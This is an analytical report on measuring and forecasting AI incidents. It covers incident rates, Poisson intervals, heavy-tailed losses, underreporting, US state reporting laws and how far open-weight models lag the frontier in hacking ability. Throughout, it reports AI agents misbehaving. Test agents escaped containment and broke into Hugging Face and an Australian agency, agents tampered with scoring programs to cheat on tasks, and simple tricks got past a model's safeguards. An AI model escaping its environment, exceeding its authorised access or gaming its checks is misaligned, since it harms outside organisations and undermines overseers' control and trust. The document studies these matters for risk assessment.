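Suppose that in one year public models make a billion agent runs and cause 1,000 incidents, while contained models make a million runs and cause one. Public models cause 1,000 times as many incidents, but both groups have the same rate of one incident per million runs. The count matters most when deciding how to help current victims, while the rate matters more when deciding whether to release a contained model, because release could increase its number of runs a thousandfold.

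### Exposure

More than a billion people use public AI systems, but developers disclose little about how much they use their own models internally. Even for the well-documented Hugging Face breach, calculating an incident rate would require knowing how many comparable runs did not end in a break-in.

| Harm | Figures available | Figures a rate would need |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm linked to chatbots | Weekly users, and OpenAI's estimate of how many show signs of suicidal planning | Outcomes for similar people with and without a chatbot |
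| Fraud with cloned voices and faces | Complaints and reported losses | Attempted frauds that used AI, including failures |
| Hacking with AI | Selected cases and banned accounts | Attempted attacks with each model |
| Break-ins during internal tests | Runs covered by a few reviews, such as Anthropic's 141,006 | All internal agent runs with internet access, by model |

The number of users is a poor measure of exposure to fraud, because one criminal can target thousands of people.

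The choice of unit can also change a rate greatly. In November 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan held a public contest to break the safeguards of AI models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 succeeded. The success rate per attempt was only 2.8%, which makes the safeguards look strong, but 1,179 people, or 26% of participants, broke a model at least once. The rate per person gives a better idea of what a determined attacker can do.

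Even runs of the same model are not always comparable. An agent tidying a customer's spreadsheet has little opportunity to hack anyone, whereas ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face breach, consisted entirely of hacking exercises and ran without the safeguards that customers get. A rate from internal tests could therefore greatly overstate the danger of the same model in public use. Exposure should be measured by the number of opportunities for the harm in question, under the safeguards in place at the time.

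### What one incident says about a rate

If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of seeing exactly k incidents is

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

where λ is the true mean for a period of that length. When an analyst has seen one incident, the usual 95% interval leaves out values of λ that would make this result too surprising. At the lower end, the chance of seeing one or more incidents is only 2.5%, so 1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025 and λ is about 0.03. At the upper end, the chance of seeing one or none is 2.5%, so e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025 and λ is about 5.6. One incident in a year is therefore compatible with a true mean of one every 40 years, and also with more than five a year.

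In the invented example, the public rate is fairly certain, since 1,000 incidents give a margin of error of about 6%. The rate for contained models could be anywhere from a fortieth of the public rate to 5.6 times that rate.

The Hugging Face breach is a single event of its kind, and the 700 agents that joined the attack count as one event because they were sharing information. The breach therefore gives the same wide range, and even that range depends on doubtful assumptions. The rate was probably not steady, because OpenAI changed its tests afterward. Analysts can also bias the estimate upward by choosing a period because a breach happened in it.

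Anthropic's review of its own tests is more informative because it includes the total number of runs. Its models broke into real systems in six of 141,006 runs. Treating those as six independent events gives a rate between one in 64,000 and one in 11,000. But the break-ins shared a cause and affected only three organizations. Counting them as three events widens the range to between one in 228,000 and one in 16,000.

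A record with no incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3. A clean record is therefore compatible with a true mean of up to about 3, at one-sided 95% confidence. A developer that completes 10,000 test runs without a break-in can rule out only rates above about three in 10,000. At that rate, a million similar customer runs a day would lead to about 300 break-ins daily.

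### Cheating and capability

Tests can supply many more observations than the incident record because researchers can repeat them and count every run. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them or crossing a boundary they should respect. Each model attempts 25 scenarios several times, and Gray Swan averages the share of runs in which the model cheated.

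| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, the open-weight models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating does not always rise with capability. GPT-6.2 Astra, a frontier model, cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, an older-generation model from Google's cheaper, faster line. Opus 5.5 is stronger than Opus 5 but cheated less than a third as often.

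Fable 5.2 is stronger than Opus 5.5 but has the same score, so the results don't show that capability makes models honest. The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, which suggests that a developer's training methods matter a lot. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences may be due to chance, but chance cannot explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

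The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lack of pattern in its tests of hacking ability. AISI did not prompt any model to cheat, and it counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task or broke the rules. Across 475 runs per model, the rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance. The true rates may be higher, because AISI's automated monitor can miss cases. AISI attributes cheating largely to how developers train a model and "not just raw capability", as quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

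Most cheating harms nobody, so a model's cheating rate can't be read directly as its incident rate. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. In a real company, that team might lose an afternoon's work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also trying to cheat on a test, but they compromised another company's servers. GPT-6.2 Astra cheats about one-eightieth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the two would have the same incident rate only if each instance of Astra's cheating were about 80 times as likely to hurt someone. A stronger model can do more when it cheats, but nobody has measured whether the difference is that large.

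Gray Swan tests models after their release, so its tracker cannot show how often contained models cheat, including the one that did most of the hacking in July. The scores also depend on the kind of misbehavior tested. Google's newest models were among the most resistant when Gray Swan tested whether outsiders could hijack agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

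### Severity and heavy tails

Average severity is the hardest term to estimate, partly because informed raters disagree about individual incidents and partly because losses can have a heavy tail, meaning that a few rare, very large events account for much of the total.

To add such a risk to the invented example, suppose that contained models have a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, which is an expected loss of $10 million a year. Suppose also that each of the 1,000 public incidents costs $10,000, which also totals $10 million a year. There is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without the billion-dollar loss, so a decade of data will normally show only the public losses. An analyst relying on that data would conclude that public models did nearly all the harm.

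The analyst may also greatly overestimate the danger from contained models. If the billion-dollar loss happens in the first year, the recorded loss from these models will be a hundred times the expected loss.

In a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible loss and a lower α means a heavier tail. For α above 1, the largest 1% of losses make up 0.01^(1 − 1/α) of the total. That share is about 5% when α is 3 but 46% when α is 1.2. In the second case, an analyst who has not yet seen the largest events will usually underestimate the average loss badly.

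Losses from AI fraud are very uneven. The FBI's AI-related complaints for 2025 averaged about $40,000, so the $26 million that Arup lost in 2024 equals about 650 average complaints. These figures are too limited to estimate α, and even with more data, past frauds would be weak evidence about the tail for contained models.

Frontier models plausibly have a heavier tail of severe harms, because the most destructive outcomes people worry about, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack without human direction, need more capability than a deepfake does. Severity also depends on where a model runs. Booth points out that behavior like that of July could have been much worse inside a hospital or a power grid. But wide deployment can also produce large losses, because a single fault in a popular model can affect millions of users at once. These arguments support taking severe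 harms from both kinds of model seriously, but they do not establish how likely such harms are.

Money is only one measure of severity, and there is no agreed way to add the death of a teenager, a stolen mailbox and a false arrest. Any single figure for average severity therefore includes a value judgment. Reporting deaths, injuries, financial losses and rights violations separately avoids hiding that judgment in a total.

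### What goes unreported

An incident with a public system reaches a news-based database only if someone notices the harm, realizes AI was involved and tells others, a journalist writes about it, and an editor finds the article. Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that all the world's reporting covers only a fraction of what people experience. He also attributes part of the rise in recorded incidents to closer press attention.

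Private and gradual harms are the easiest to miss. Simon Mylius, an MIT researcher who works on classifying AI incidents, notes that losses of privacy and erosion of rights can look minor one at a time but add up to a great deal of harm. Someone unfairly rejected by a hiring program may never learn that a program made the decision.

User complaints suggest that a lot of damage by public agents never makes the news. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents, more than twice the AI Incident Database's highest entry number in July. The project collected the reports from programming and discussion websites and used a language model to classify them. The model rated the harm as negligible or minor in 79% of cases and as severe, meaning irreversible or critical, in 121 (3.4%). Nobody has verified the reports,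 and people who post on such sites aren't typical users.

Fewer people are in a position to report harm from contained models. Often only the developer knows that the model exists, and outsiders who suffer an attack may not be able to identify the model responsible, as happened to Hugging Face. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company and that models had broken out of test environments before. On July 20, a day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI disclosed that it had shut down another internal model after that model escaped its isolated environment. The employee did not say how many escapes there had been or whether any had harmed an outsider, so most may have been near misses.

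Reporting can also change suddenly, as it did when the Hugging Face breach prompted developers to search their old records. Those searches explain at least part of the jump in known incidents with contained models in the second half of 2026, so the jump does not show that these models became more dangerous that summer.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing two databases. If one has n₁ incidents, the other has n₂, and m appear in both, the total is roughly n₁n₂/m. This works only if the databases find incidents independently. The main AI databases draw on much of the same news, so they overlap more than independent ones would, and the formula would give too low a total. It also cannot account for incidents that never had a chance of becoming public, which include most internal ones.

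### What developers must report by law

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. They define four kinds in the same terms:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
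- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not apply to tests designed to provoke such behavior.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to property losses above $1 billion. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

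The laws can require disclosure even if an incident doesn't risk casualties or damage above those thresholds. A single injury is enough if it results from stolen weights or loss of control, and deception of the developer can be reportable without any injury or damage. A risk of mass casualties is not enough by itself, because some harm must already have occurred unless the model has deceived its developer. Booth's report in TIME that the laws require disclosure only if an incident risks exceeding the thresholds is therefore incomplete.

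TIME's account is more accurate for purely financial damage. If a model escaped and caused $900 million in losses without injuring anyone, its developer would have to report it only if the deception clause applied. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank, told Booth that only "the most grievous incidents" would be reported. That is a fair criticism of the property damage threshold, but not of the rule on injuries.

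The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and its known losses were far below $1 billion, so it could be reportable only as deception. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and ExploitGym measured hacking ability and was not designed to provoke an escape. But a regulator would also have to decide that the agents had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI and shown a materially higher catastrophic risk, and both points are arguable. New York's law could not have applied in July 2026 because it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

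Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, says the version lawmakers originally passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the breach. A National Law Review summary, apparently based on that version, supports him. It lists a critical failure of technical or administrative controls as a reportable incident, which could plausibly cover agents escaping from a test. The original version would also have taken effect before the breach, 90 days after becoming law in 2025.

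A report to the state would not have informed the public, however, because both laws exempt incident reports from public records requests. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries with anonymized totals from January 2027, and New York's new AI office must do so from January 2028. The reporting forms include a question about whether an incident involved internal use, so the summaries could eventually give separate figures for such incidents, though neither law requires this.

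| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force by July 2026 | Yes | No |
| Deadline for a report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

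All frontier developers must report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face penalties for failing to do so. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White single out the 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's law.

The state laws will not provide the missing exposure figures either. Large developers must send the states regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the summaries need not include how many times a model ran. California's bill would originally have made such assessments public, but an analysis for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers later made the summaries confidential.

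Both laws also define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of its rank on the date of an incident. An old model above that threshold remains covered after newer models overtake it, while a voice cloner or small chatbot below it is exempt. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with other general-purpose models. The official figures will therefore contain little information about the simpler systems behind much everyday harm.

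### The direction of each bias

In the table, a bias "favors" the systems it makes look safer than they are. The biases do not all favor the same systems, and nobody knows how large they are, so they may not cancel out.

| Source of bias | Side it favors | Can analysts correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public systems have far more use | Contained models, in raw counts | Partly, if developers publish internal runs and the safeguards in place |
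| Internal tests often run without safeguards | Widely deployed models, in rates per run | Partly, by testing the same model with and without safeguards |
| Very few known incidents with contained models | Either side | No, but an interval shows the uncertainty, and near misses add evidence |
| Rare, very large losses are missing from short records | The side with the heavier tail, probably frontier models | Only with models that depend on disputed assumptions |
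| News misses private and gradual harm | Widely deployed systems | Partly, through surveys, complaints and court records |
| Developers control most information about internal events | Contained models | Partly, through mandatory reports and outside audits |
| Reporting laws cover only models above a computing threshold | Weaker systems, in official figures | Yes, by extending the laws or combining them with other records |

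## How long restricted abilities stay restricted

An ability that only a few organizations can use this year may be in a free, downloadable model next year, so the record of harm from public systems goes out of date quickly. The usual measure is the capability lag, the time between an ability first appearing in a frontier model and in an open-weight model. Some restrictions end sooner because the developer starts selling the ability with safeguards, as Anthropic did two months after it announced Mythos Preview. Open weights matter more for misuse because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies.

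### How abilities spread

An ability most often stops being restricted because a rival developer catches up. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. The average gap in score was similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner points out that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls steeply once someone has reached it. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026, illustrates the falling cost of catching up. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, released in June, and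 that Z.ai attributes all of the improvement to further training.

Developers can also train a model on another model's outputs, a technique called distillation. The owners of the copied models often forbid it. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the US government's science adviser accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, of distilling Anthropic's models. Anthropic reported only one misuse of its Fable and Mythos classes, which was illicit distillation.

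Sources disagree about how much a copier gains. A White House memorandum of April 23, 2026 said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this used to be true but no longer always is, and gives the hacking ability of GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. Either way, a copier needs many answers from the original model, so containment blocks this route fairly well until the developer starts selling access to the model.

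If a model's weights were stolen or leaked, the lag would shrink to almost nothing. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. The criminals who tried to reach an unreleased Claude model in 2026 were seeking access, which Anthropic could have cut off, but it would have had no way to disable a stolen copy of the weights.

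### The AI Security Institute's estimate

The best-documented figures come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks. AISI's internal tests had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

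AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out how a program functions. The easiest 18 required a technical background but little security experience, while the hardest eight would normally require at least ten years in the field. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for it.

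For each open-weight model, AISI then looked for closed models with similar results and counted the months between the releases.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
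| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None (it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

V4-Pro's result on The Last Ones falls outside the headline range of 4 to 7 months. Sonnet 4.5 did better than V4-Pro, even though it came out seven months earlier and was already behind the frontier in hacking. The headline range therefore describes the best open-weight model of the time, GLM-5.2, not open-weight models in general. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had only a few networks. It also could not tell whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

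The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. A low price partly makes up for a lower success rate when an attacker can repeat the attack against many targets.

AISI's method can measure a lag only after it has ended. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had observed. No open-weight model had matched them by July, so the estimate excludes those gaps and may understate how long the hardest abilities stay restricted. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April jumps.

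The same lag in months also means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks that frontier models can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time human experts need. As of February 2026, that length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If the lag is L months and the doubling time is d months, frontier models can handle tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as open-weight models can. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, those tasks are 1.8 times as long for a lag of 4 months and 2.8 times as long for a lag of 7 months. The newest models have outpaced that trend, so the gap in ability may not have narrowed even though the lag has.

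### Other estimates

*Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, an AISI official, suggested in June that open-source models were five to seven months behind frontier models. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on hacking, a lag of four months. On general ability, it found GLM-5.2 comparable to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months.

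Epoch AI's figures, by contrast, suggest that hacking ability spreads more slowly than general ability. Epoch AI puts the average lag for general ability at four months, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag for hacking, based on GLM-5.3. The groups tested different models on different tasks, so it isn't clear which ability spreads faster. Raschka's figure for the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days as of December 3, 2026, is shorter than all of these. Together, the figures support only a rough estimate of three to seven months for the best open-weight model's lag.

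### An ability first restricted in April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, as the first model that could build sophisticated software exploits from start to finish without human help. An exploit is a program or method that uses a flaw to break into a system. If open-weight models lag 4 to 7 months behind, they should have gained this ability between August 7 and November 7.

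| Open-weight model | Release of weights | Time since April 7 | Evidence against the Mythos standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Planned by July 27 | 3.6 months | Clearly short of it |
| GLM-5.3 | Late August | 4.7 months | Close in building exploits, weaker on long attacks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Planned for early November | About 7 months | Early scores suggest it may be stronger than GLM-5.3 |

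*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, a test involving a multi-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times.

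GLM-5.3 came much closer. Z.ai announced it on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights after testing the model with vetted security partners, under a license that lets anyone use and alter them.

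Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits on its own. In *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, Abdullahi (2026) describes the result as near parity with Mythos Preview. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

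Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose to restrict Mythos Preview, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, agrees that GLM-5.3 crossed the Mythos threshold, although he thinks people have exaggerated the danger from open models.

Other results are less impressive. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it was behind the leading models. Barry's lag of 6 to 7 months would put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview was available outside Anthropic. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight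 models would match it in October or early November.

The forecast therefore held for building exploits, an ability that open-weight models gained in under five months. In tests through October, they narrowed the gap on long attacks against whole networks but did not close it. These counts start from Anthropic's announcement, and the company must have had the ability internally before then, so the full lag is somewhat longer.

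### Running on ordinary computers

Anyone can download GLM-5.3, but few people can run it at home because it has hundreds of billions of parameters. Most users will rent computing power or pay a hosting company, which could in principle notice an attack. Its abilities take longer to reach ordinary computers, because small models first have to match the scores of older, larger ones.

Prateek Puri of the RAND research institute measured this trend in *Small models, big threats* (2026). For more than 5,000 open models on a public ranking, he averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. For a given date and average score, he took all the models that had beaten that score and found the size that a quarter of them were at or below. By this measure, the size needed for a score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year, equivalent to a drop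 from 70 billion parameters to 7 billion.

If the decline was steady, the model size needed halved about every 3.6 months. But the data cover abilities far below those of Mythos Preview, since the best model in the ranking scored only 52% and the newest Llama model Puri tracked came out in December 2024. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned some models to do well on the tests.

Puri then estimated the computing power needed to run harmful campaigns with models of under 30 billion parameters. He started from real cases, including a network of fake accounts that spread disinformation around the Brexit referendum and an email scam that cost companies millions of dollars. He broke each campaign down into the text, images and audio it needed and measured the computing power for each. He varied uncertain quantities, such as the length of a cloned voice message, to get a range of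 estimates.

Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware. Ten old Nvidia V100 chips, which cost a few thousand dollars in total second-hand, would be enough even for the high estimates. The ordinary business and research tasks that Puri measured all needed more computing power than the campaigns, so a chip limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop a lot of legitimate work.

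The simulation shows that cheap hardware could produce enough material, but it doesn't show that the material would fool anyone. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough. He cites experiments in which an open model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group, and in which people correctly identified fake faces or voices only about 60% of the time. The ability needed for fraud and disinformation has probably been available on consumer hardware for some time.

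Advanced hacking ability is further from reaching home computers. GLM-5.3 is more than ten times larger than Puri's 30-billion-parameter limit. Even at the rate he found, a model small enough to run on a good home computer would take a year or more to match it. This estimate is rough because small models may gain hacking ability more slowly than they improve on tests.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time between an ability reaching the frontier and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She was arguing against proposals to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals indefinitely. Restricting a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, would mean watching ever more people and ever smaller computers as the cost of that ability falls. She expects such controls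 to become more invasive and less effective over time.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an ability that has spread to a given extent. For example, a bank adapts to voice cloning by calling customers back before sending large transfers, whether or not anyone limits the software.

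Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide release, and researchers can get better at predicting which abilities are coming, so that preparation starts earlier. Z.ai's two-week delay lengthened the buffer only slightly, adding about a tenth to the roughly 143 days between the Mythos announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

Anthropic tried to use the buffer through Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but users are not protected until the fixes reach them.

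Five months is also short for other kinds of preparation. Toner's examples include educating the operators of critical infrastructure and planning for recovery after a major attack, and few public bodies could finish either that quickly. She accepts that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast or several new threats emerge at once, and she doesn't offer it as a defense against models that act against their developers' wishes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage before anyone outside OpenAI had their abilities, so there was no buffer.

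### Test scores and practical ability

A model can do well on a test without being much use to a criminal. The Last Ones has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers built in. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 also violated Irregular's instructions in evaluations separate from the simulated attacks.

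Inflated scores distort the estimated lag only if open-weight models' scores are inflated more than closed models', because the lag comes from comparing the two. There are some signs of this. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, notes that GLM-5.2 was further behind on AISI's simulated networks than on AISI's short tasks, and suggests that open models sometimes generalize less well than their scores imply. Four open-weight models also cheated more often than every OpenAI and Anthropic model in Gray Swan's tests. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. On balance, the practical lag is probably closer to seven months than four, and possibly longer for the hardest work.

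An experiment by Epoch AI is better evidence of practical ability, because it used real software. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out what the fixes were for and built attacks that succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack took at most 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing. No hosting company's safeguards interrupted the work.

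The Firefox work as a whole cost Ament and colleagues more than $100,000, and they spent a similar sum on Chrome without success. They also attacked their own copies of the browser. Lambert observes that a real attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website, and that a browser flaw is only one step toward doing harm.

Lambert had written a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he could find little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of critical software flaws then appeared, which people named "Black October". Lambert still largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. The wave is inconclusive evidence against his view, since defenders also use AI to find flaws and he gives no evidence that open-weight models were behind it.

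### The frontier's lead

How capable open-weight models are may matter less than how far they lag behind frontier models. If defenders always have better models than attackers, they can find and fix flaws first. Toner thinks this works to some extent in some cases, and that it is one part of using the buffer well.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that the absolute level of capability matters more. Criminals who run a capable model privately can have it manage the stages of an attack with nobody watching, and most of what they do doesn't require the best model in the world.

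The dispute also concerns how quickly defenders can act. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself in July. A critic, Papadatos, calls Delangue's argument overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

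The Firefox results support Papadatos on this point. A defender with a frontier model may find a flaw first, but publishing the fix also shows attackers where the flaw is, and they can now use an open-weight model to exploit it before the fix reaches users' systems. A lead of several months is most useful to organizations that can update all their systems within hours, such as large cloud companies, and much less useful to a hospital with old equipment that nobody can take offline.

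## Forecasting where the next serious incidents will come from

Forecasters of AI incidents have to work from an incomplete record, much of it about models that newer ones have overtaken. Their forecasts are easier to check and correct if they set out their assumptions in order:

1. Choose a minimum severity and a closing date.
2. Write rules for deciding whether the event has happened, including how to classify the model.
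3. Choose a reference class, which is a set of past events similar to the one in question.
4. Work out the base rate, which is how often events in that class have happened.
5. Adjust the base rate for growing use, for abilities that will spread before the closing date, and for new safeguards.
6. State a probability and say what evidence would change it.

How severe an incident must be to count can affect a forecast more than any later step in making it. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters") and the general public. LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports results from May and June 2026, when the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median forecast for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than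 10% of the world's population within five years was 1% by 2050 if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

### Rules for settling a forecast

LEAP also asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

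State of AI Report's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* predicts that a cyberattack using deepfakes or AI agents will trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. Its rules are similarly strict, counting only an urgent session of the UN Security Council or formal NATO consultations held in response to a specific attack. The Security Council's scheduled debate on AI in September 2025 therefore didn't qualify, and nothing else had as of July 2026.

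A forecast about weaker and frontier models should classify the model by its rank and access on the day of the incident, and it should name the ranking and margin used to define "frontier". For example, "frontier" could mean within five points of the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. The forecast should also list "unknown model" as a possible result, because reports of fraud often fail to identify the software. Otherwise a forecaster can assume afterward that the most likely model was used and count the forecast as correct.

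### Will a contained model compromise another outside organization?

A precise version of this question is whether, between December 5, 2026 and December 4, 2027, a contained model will gain unauthorized access to the private systems or data of an organization other than its developer, without anyone intending to attack that organization.

A model already on public sale would not count as contained, even if the developer was testing it internally at the time. An event involving several models, such as the Hugging Face breach, would count if a contained model carried out at least one of the steps that gained access. Failed attempts would not count, which rules out several events in the Associated Press timeline of AI safety incidents, including the attempts on Canada's national archive.

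The rules also need to allow time for disclosure. The Australian government said in September that OpenAI's agents had hacked an agency that held Medicare data, read non-public information and gained write access to file servers. The attack took place in June, but OpenAI didn't tell the government until September 10 (Nolan, 2026, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*). A forecaster could reasonably allow six months after the closing date for the developer, the victim or a government to confirm an event.

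The simplest starting point is a base rate that counts the Hugging Face breach as one event in one year. A single event is compatible with a very wide range of true rates, so a forecaster has to average over the possible rates. This requires a prior, which is the weight each rate gets before the data come in.

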